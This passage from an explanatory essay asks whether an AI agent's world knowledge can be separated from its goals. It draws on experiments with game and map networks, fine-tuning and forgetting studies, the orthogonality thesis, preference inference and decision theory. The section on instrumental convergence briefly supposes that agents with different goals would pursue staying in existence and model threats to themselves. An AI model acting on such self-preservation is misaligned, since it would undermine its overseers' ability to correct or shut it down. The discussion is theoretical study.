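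Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in Othello. When they trained one of their networks to draw the board, it often misplaced discs, but the board it drew still had the right set of legal moves. Such a network resembles a value-equivalent model, with legal next moves in place of values. The loss also penalises errors about later moves, but many networks can process the whole game again at every step, so what they compute at one step only has to be enough to predict the next move.

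Grouping states by their legal moves doesn't have to destroy other knowledge, though. Beckmann and colleagues found that their Manhattan network represented intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but its representations still distinguished nearly all of the intersections. The grouping even helped, because a network that mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal turns can still choose a legal turn.

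### Tests of large models

Vafa and colleagues also tried the force problem on the large language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models had surely read Newton's law many times, so they probably had trouble recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

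Tests from 2026 still find gaps. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked whether seven leading models gave consistent probabilities for related questions. For example, a model's probability that a street will be wet should equal the average of its probabilities with and without rain, weighted by its probability of rain. Two of the models were consistent to within about two percentage points on average. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running while events followed from one another. Scores fell as less of the world's structure was provided, and every model was weakest at checking what caused what. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which leading models did little better than chance at predicting the results of several physical actions in a row, although people found it easy.

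These tests measure how a model uses its knowledge, so a model can score low because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use it. The Manhattan network shows how easily we could confuse the two.

### What training on goals does to the knowledge

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions, solve problems or act as an agent. In fine-tuning by imitation, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from a reward. Either method might overwrite what the model learned from text.

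*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation by training a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's other abilities. With imitation, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop in those abilities.

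The explanation seems to be how much the model's behaviour has to change. In a smaller experiment, a network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. A network that already labels a 4 as 4 can keep doing so. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions like this because it builds on answers the network already gives. Imitation may instead train the network to label every even digit 0, which is just as correct but a much bigger change.

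Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change in behaviour as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new behaviour on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. When they chose imitation examples that kept the divergence as small as possible, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training with a reward therefore doesn't protect knowledge by itself. Reinforcement learning that greatly changed a model's behaviour would presumably cause more forgetting than these short runs on single tasks did.

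Language models sometimes seem to forget knowledge they still have. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then briefly retrained it on half of the old task's data, and its accuracy on the other half rose far above 10%. The retraining should have had almost no effect on that half if the knowledge were gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt can also sometimes bring back a lost ability. It finds that old facts can stay hidden indefinitely if the change that hides them keeps helping with the new ones.

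Other repairs are weaker evidence of what the model kept. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on one task badly damaged performance on at least one other benchmark in 13 of 14 cases. For example, training a model on medical questions drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematics. The proposed repair uses the original model's weights, so the recovered knowledge may come from those weights rather than from the fine-tuned model. *HyperRepair* (2026) restores abilities by attaching an extra network, so they may come from that network instead.

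Reinforcement learning can also build on what a model learned from predicting text. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to simplify logic circuits. Afterwards it could find short solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024. In their smaller experiments, such gains depended on the network having learned to combine basic steps during pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, in chess and mathematics, a model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

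Developers can protect general knowledge by continuing to train on ordinary text. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning improved the prediction of unseen text in all eight comparisons, but usually reduced reasoning accuracy.

### Agents that learn to predict

A language model acting as an agent might type a command and read the computer's reply. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the commands according to whether the task succeeded, but doesn't train the model to predict the replies. MuZero's loss likewise doesn't train its model to predict observations, although the language model starts with everything it learned from text.

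Several projects have therefore added prediction back. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained agents to predict the replies during reinforcement learning, which improved their performance with almost no extra computation. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first trained the model to predict what would happen next, then trained it on task rewards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found that world-model training raised the accuracy of the predictions an agent made in its reasoning before acting, from 69.9% to 78.3%. *From Word to World* (2025) found that the benefits of such training depend on how well the data cover the behaviour in question.

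Designers can also deliberately make a text-based world model task-shaped. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) trained models to simulate web pages for an agent and judged each predicted page by whether it would lead the agent to take the same actions as the real page. Such a model could get the colour of a shop's banner wrong without affecting the agent's actions, unless the agent's next task were to report the colour.

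*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models' weights changed when the models were trained to predict what would happen next, to maximise reward, or to do one after the other. Prediction and reward training drew on many of the same input features but changed the network's output in nearly perpendicular directions. This suggests that an agent's knowledge and its policy can be partly separate within the network. However, unrelated directions in a large network are usually close to perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence of an organised division. Adding a prediction loss during reinforcement learning improved on ordinary policy training, which suggests that ordinary training preserves less knowledge of the world than it could.

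### Changing the goal by changing the prompt

A user can ask a language model to argue for a new tax, and then ask the same model to argue against it. Only the prompt changes, so the weights must contain enough knowledge to serve both goals. This is good evidence of separability in content. A model that did well at enough deep goals in this way would also meet the main condition of the theorem on general agents, though the tests of multi-step prediction suggest that this condition is hard to meet.

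Prompting is weaker evidence of separability in structure, because it doesn't show how the network turns a request into behaviour. The best evidence of structural separability comes from the Manhattan network trained on random walks, whose prompt includes the destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a signal in its activations, which they call a goal compass, that encodes the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to north, the taxi went roughly north, whatever its destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. So the network represents where the streets are separately from where to go, and an engineer can change the second while leaving the first largely intact.

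This is the strongest case for knowledge that serves any goal, though "any goal" here means any destination in one small, unchanging world. Even there, the parts aren't fully independent. Changing only the destination weakened the signal for the taxi's current position in 87% of cases.

A prompt also can't remove every tendency that training leaves behind. This network learned from random walks, so its taxi wanders, often overshooting the destination and looping back, whatever destination the prompt gives. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that controls this tendency, and by adjusting it they could make the taxi drive almost straight to its destination. The tendency was separable in this case, but only for someone who had access to the activations and knew which direction to adjust. Fine-tuning can also have effects that persist across prompts. The model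 trained on medical questions got worse at mathematics even though the prompts asked for mathematics.

### Facts that answer only some questions

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) makes the strongest case against knowledge that serves any goal. Detkov and Thomson tested whether models can infer what follows from the facts they have learned. In one of their artificial worlds, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if going left from place 2 leads to place 1, going right from place 1 must lead to place 2. They trained networks on 95% of the moves in worlds with 1,024 places and tested them on the other 5%, all of which could be inferred from the training moves.

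Networks trained to predict each next place learned the training moves but did no better than chance on moves left out of training. When the researchers hid the places in between, so that a network had to predict where two moves in a row would lead, average accuracy rose to 96% across three kinds of rule. The routes were the same in both cases, so next-step prediction had given the networks all the facts they needed to work out the missing moves, but not in a form they could use.

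Detkov and Thomson found the same with pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on family relations and similar facts about 512 people with invented names. When trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models almost never named Dana's grandparent correctly. Across this and another kind of deduction, they were right about 1% of the time. When trained on "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" instead, they named the right grandparent 73% of the time.

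The second wording nearly states the answer, so this test is easier than it looks. In the artificial worlds, removing these hints lowered accuracy on such questions from 92% to 50%, but ordinary next-step training still failed completely. The models did not learn to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines" with either wording, probably because a parent can have several children.

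These models had to answer immediately from facts stored in their weights. A person who couldn't immediately name Dana's grandparent would first recall her parent and then that parent's parent, and a language model that reasons in writing can do the same. Whether a model's knowledge serves a new goal may therefore depend both on whether training stored the relevant facts and on whether the model can recall and combine them.

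## Does this show that an agent's knowledge cannot be separated from its goals?

MuZero's reward helps determine what its model contains, and even a network trained only to predict may store facts in a form that can be used to answer some questions but not others. Both findings count against the idea that an engineer could remove an agent's goal and put in another. They don't refute the orthogonality thesis, a weaker claim that is easy to confuse with this idea and concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

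### Any goal, but not in the same agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

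In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defended a narrower version that excludes goals too complex to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that for nearly any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it. He doesn't try to show that one agent's intelligence and goals can vary freely over time.

Task-shaped models are compatible with the thesis. Suppose one robot is rewarded for being at the door, and its model has two states, door and bench. Another is rewarded when a lamp is blue, and its model has two states, red and blue. Each plans perfectly for its own goal, which the thesis allows. But if an engineer swaps their lists of rewards, neither robot can work out what to do, because its model has none of the states on its new list.

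The orthogonality thesis doesn't require agents to have separate beliefs and desires. David Hume held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act, which would support the thesis. But Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. It could hold for a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

For some designs the stronger idea is trivially true. If programmers give an agent its utility function (a score for every outcome) as a separate piece of code, they can replace it with another. Armstrong sets this case aside as too easy, because neural networks, evolved programs and humans don't work that way.

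One of Armstrong's arguments for the harder cases involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If an agent of ordinary intelligence could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, the two together would pursue the agent's goal with superhuman skill, so anyone who rejects the thesis has to say that oracles are impossible. Armstrong finds it implausible that an agent could predict well for one goal and automatically lose that ability if its goal changed, but this happens to the door robot, which can't predict which action will turn the lamp blue. The oracle argument still holds, because it needs only one system that can predict broadly, but it doesn't show that any capable agent could serve as the oracle.

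### Could a narrow goal rule out high intelligence?

Most of the critics Armstrong answers think intelligence pushes agents towards morality. A. Kornai, for example, starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Task-shaped models suggest a different objection. High intelligence requires broad knowledge, and an agent with a narrow goal has no use for it, so perhaps no highly intelligent agent could have a narrow goal.

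This objection to the thesis fails. Designers can let an agent explore before they give it a task, as Plan2Explore does, and the task can then be as narrow as they like. A narrow goal can also require broad knowledge if the agent must pursue it in a changing world. But the objection does make it doubtful that training on a narrow reward alone, in a narrow environment, would produce a highly intelligent agent. Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but do not prove it.

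Bostrom's definition of intelligence also includes general skill at prediction. A program that beats every human at Go but can't predict anything else isn't very intelligent by this definition. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more separable in content its knowledge should be, simply by definition. MuZero is evidence about agents that are very good at a narrow task, and it may be a poor guide to agents that can predict almost anything.

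### An argument against separability

The case that knowledge depends on goals all the way down goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with limited capacity does best if it models only what its goal needs.
2. So what its model contains depends on its goal.
3. So its model will not serve a different goal.
4. So the agent has no knowledge apart from its goals.

The first step is plausible for an agent with a single fixed goal and very little capacity. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of fitting a model to planning was greatest for the smallest models. Every real agent has limited capacity, but for many the limit isn't tight. For example, MuZero's latent state in Go has more than enough room for the whole board.

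Learning to predict more can also help an agent achieve the goal it already has. Self-prediction, for example, greatly raised EfficientZero's Atari scores, although the self-prediction loss doesn't include reward. An agent that is still learning doesn't know what it needs to predict to achieve its goal, and broad prediction is one way to find out. "Does best" could therefore refer to the best small model for a trained agent, which may be very narrow, or to the best way to train that agent, which may involve learning a good deal more.

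Goals can change too. Suppose the designers of the door robot think there is a 1% chance that they will later reward it for a blue lamp instead. Starting from a red lamp, a robot that can't predict the colour and chooses by coin toss would then earn 4.5, and a robot that can predict it would earn 9. Modelling the lamp is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the robot's reward on the original task by less than about 0.045 out of 10. That is a small amount, but modelling one extra bit in a large network may well reduce the reward by less. The original task's reward doesn't account for the possible change, though, so the designers have to add a loss or some data that does.

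### From one goal to another

The second step is right if "depends" means that the goal is one cause of what the model contains. The training data are another cause, since of the Manhattan networks, only the one trained on random walks had a good map.

A goal can determine what a model contains without making the model useful only for that goal. Nautical charts leave out most of what is on land because sailors don't need it, but smugglers and the coastguard can use the same chart, though a hiker can't. The door robot's model would be just as good for a robot whose goal was to avoid the door.

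This is why the third step doesn't follow. Its claim is true of some new goals and false of others, and the proportion depends on how we count goals. If a reward list gives each of the lamp world's four states either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible lists. The door robot's model can express the four that depend only on position. With ten lamps there would be $2^{2048}$ lists, and the model could still express only four, so by this count it would serve almost none of the possible goals.

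However, nearly all of those lists are arbitrary patterns of positions and colours that nobody would want. The goals of people and animals tend to have means in common. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. His thesis is about actions, but it also has a consequence for knowledge, because an agent that plans to stay in existence has to model what could destroy it.

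Suppose both robots run on batteries, and the only charger is at the bench. The blue-lamp robot has to track its own position to reach the charger before it runs down, so its model now includes position, colour and charge. If an engineer gives it the door robot's reward, it can work out what to do. The door robot also needs to track its charge, but it still has no reason to learn about the lamp, so it can't take over the other robot's goal. Needing the same means, such as a charged battery, makes an agent's model more general but doesn't guarantee that the model includes what a new goal is about.

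The transfer experiments are consistent with this mixed answer. Dreamer's cheetah, trained to run forward, couldn't use its model to run backward, while much of what Leela encodes about how pieces move would also help a player who was trying to lose. The theorems on general agents cover the other extreme, where an agent is competent at a very large number of goals.

The fourth step can be read in two ways, and it fails on both. If it means that the agent knows nothing another goal could use, it fails along with the third step. It could instead mean that no part of the agent holds only knowledge, but the door robot is a counterexample, because its narrow model is separate from its list of rewards. Showing that knowledge and goals can't be separate parts requires an argument that isn't about capacity, and philosophers have offered several.

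### One signal that describes and directs

The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, begins with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag, whereas if an inventory doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. The inventory describes, as a belief does, and the shopping list directs, as a desire does.

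Millikan argues that some representations both describe the world and direct action. She names them "pushmi-pullyu representations" after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. One example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call describes the situation, because it works properly only if there is food there. It also directs the chicks, because its function is to get them to come and eat. The chicks presumably respond to the call directly, without forming a belief that there is food, combining it with a desire to eat and concluding that they should go.

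On her account, such a signal is more primitive than a belief or a desire, not a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal, which takes some ability to reason. Storing facts with no immediate use is therefore a more advanced ability. She would expect evolution to have produced separate beliefs and desires later, by dividing up something that originally did both jobs.

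MuZero's policy prior is something like the hen's call, since it leads straight to actions, while its search is closer to reasoning. But Millikan's account might class even the model as primitive. Honeybees seem to have an inner map on which another bee's dance marks the position of nectar. Millikan argues that if a bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark both describes and directs, even though it is on a map. By that standard, a model that an agent uses for only one goal is not purely descriptive, even if it closely resembles a map.

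This is a good reason to doubt that every agent with a model has beliefs in the full sense, but a weaker reason to think that the information can't serve another goal. A rat that had learned what the hen's call means could use it to steal the food. Whether the chick could also use the call for another goal depends on what other cognitive abilities it has. So a more capable user can separate the information in a signal from its usual goal, even if the animal that normally uses the signal can't.

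It is also unclear whether pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe the world and direct action, are a special kind. Millikan's theory, teleosemantics, explains a representation's meaning by its biological function. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations both describe and direct, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations do. If he is right, the theory can't use the label "pushmi-pullyu" to distinguish a hen's call from a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, and the label tells us nothing in particular about task-shaped agents.

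### What behaviour can't tell us

There is a more general problem with separating knowledge from goals if all we have to go on is behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The planner $p$ includes everything that comes between an agent's goals and its actions, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The question is whether an observer who knows the environment and the whole policy perfectly can work out both $p$ and the reward function $R$.

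An observer can't work out a robot's goal from its behavior alone, even if the observer knows everything the robot would do. Suppose a robot goes to the door and presses forever. Its goal may be to reach the door, and it plans well. Its goal may instead be to reach the bench, and it plans as badly as possible. Or it may have no goal and act this way regardless. Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

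Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. From any correct pair we can compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards. This silly explanation is therefore never much longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little code, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it. The two researchers also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a human would be much longer than the silly ones, because it has to describe exactly how strong each bias is.

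An observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational to choose a sensible pair. People often agree when they judge one another's aims, which they do all the time, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

*General agents contain world models* relates its theorem to two older problems, planning and inferring an agent's goal. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Goal inference usually derives the goal from the policy and a model. The theorem recovers the model from the policy and the goal. An observer who has only the policy, like Armstrong and Mindermann's, faces a much harder problem.

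The agent may still have separate parts for knowledge and goals. An engineer who can edit the robot's reward list could add a reward for reaching the bench, and of the three robots described above, only the one that plans well would go there. The engineer could also read the code or find out what the designers rewarded in training. The result is a serious obstacle to working out what humans want, because nobody can swap a person's goals and see what happens. It is much less serious for an artificial agent with a prompt or a vector of reward weights that can be changed.

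### Trading belief against desire

A milder ambiguity remains even if we assume that an agent is perfectly consistent. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an agent ranks statements by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out theorems on when probabilities and utilities fit such a ranking and how far the ranking fixes them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the formulas. Set the scale so that learning nothing new has a utility of 0. If a probability $P$ and a utility $U$ fit the ranking, then so do

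$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\big(1+c\,U(A)\big),\qquad U'(A)=\frac{U(A)}{1+c\,U(A)}$$

for any number $c$ that keeps every new probability above zero. With $c=0.5$, for example, these two people have the same preferences:

| Tomorrow's weather | Ann: probability, utility | Ben: probability, utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 25%, 1 | 37.5%, 0.67 |
| Cloud | 50%, 0 | 50%, 0 |
| Storm | 12.5% + 12.5%, −1 | 12.5%, −2 |

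Ann thinks a storm is twice as likely as Ben does, and Ben minds storms twice as much as she does. For each kind of weather, probability times utility is the same for both. Each would be equally happy to hear "cloud" or "sun or storm", and they rank all other news the same way.

The ambiguity disappears if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any $c$ other than zero would then push some probability to zero or below. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions another remedy, which is to take the agent's judgements about what is more probable as given, alongside its preferences. Leonard Savage's theory gets unique probabilities by using a larger set of preferences. Broome points out that these include preferences about gambles that may be causally impossible, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather.

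*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that choices alone don't uniquely determine even Savage's probabilities. Separating them from utilities takes a further assumption. Suppose someone will pay twice as much for a ticket that wins if it rains as for one that wins if it doesn't. They may think rain is twice as likely as no rain, or they may think the two are equally likely but value money twice as much when it rains. If we assume that money is worth the same to them in any weather, we get the first explanation, but we can't tell from their choices whether to assume that.

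So preferences alone may not determine which beliefs and desires an agent has. Ann's and Ben's can differ only within limits, however, since they agree about what is possible and about which news is better. We can also use evidence other than preferences. If a network's designers trained it to output a probability of rain that matches how often it rains, we can read the probability from that output instead of inferring it from what the agent would pay for a ticket.

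### Is there a utility function inside MuZero?

AI safety researchers have argued about whether an agent like MuZero has a distinct part that holds its goal. One view is that a designer could combine a learned world model and a planner with a hand-written utility function, such as one that counts diamonds. On this view, mistakes in the learned parts might make the agent less effective but wouldn't change its goal. The opposing view is that the closest thing to a utility function in MuZero is a learned prediction of reward, and that nobody knows how goals work inside a network trained to pursue that prediction.

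Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different designs. The hand-written function would be structurally separable, but MuZero has no such function. What happens if an engineer replaces only MuZero's reward prediction?

Suppose the lamp robot has a perfect model, including the lamp, but its value estimates, 10 at the door and 9 at the bench, still come from when it earned its reward at the door. The engineer changes the predicted reward to 1 for each step that begins with the lamp blue. The robot is at the door and the lamp is blue, so it should move. If it looks one step ahead, pressing seems worth $1+0.9\times10=10$ and moving $1+0.9\times9=9.1$, so it presses, as it did before. If it looks two steps ahead, moving twice is worth $1+0.9+0.81\times10=10$ and the best plan that starts with a press is worth 9.1, so it moves.

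The value estimates still reflect the old goal, but the discount reduces their weight with every step of search. In the lamp world, two steps are enough for replacing the reward prediction to change the agent's behaviour. In Atari, with a discount of 0.997, the old estimates keep 98.5% of their weight after five steps, so replacing the reward prediction alone would probably change MuZero's behaviour much less.

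A hand-written goal also needs something in the model to refer to. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* imagines editing a person's value function so that every thought involving the moon becomes very attractive. The person might start collecting moon trading cards or want to travel to the moon. This is close to the ideal of replacing one goal with another, and it works because people already have a concept of the moon. The same edit could not make the door robot value the blue lamp, because no state in its model represents the lamp.
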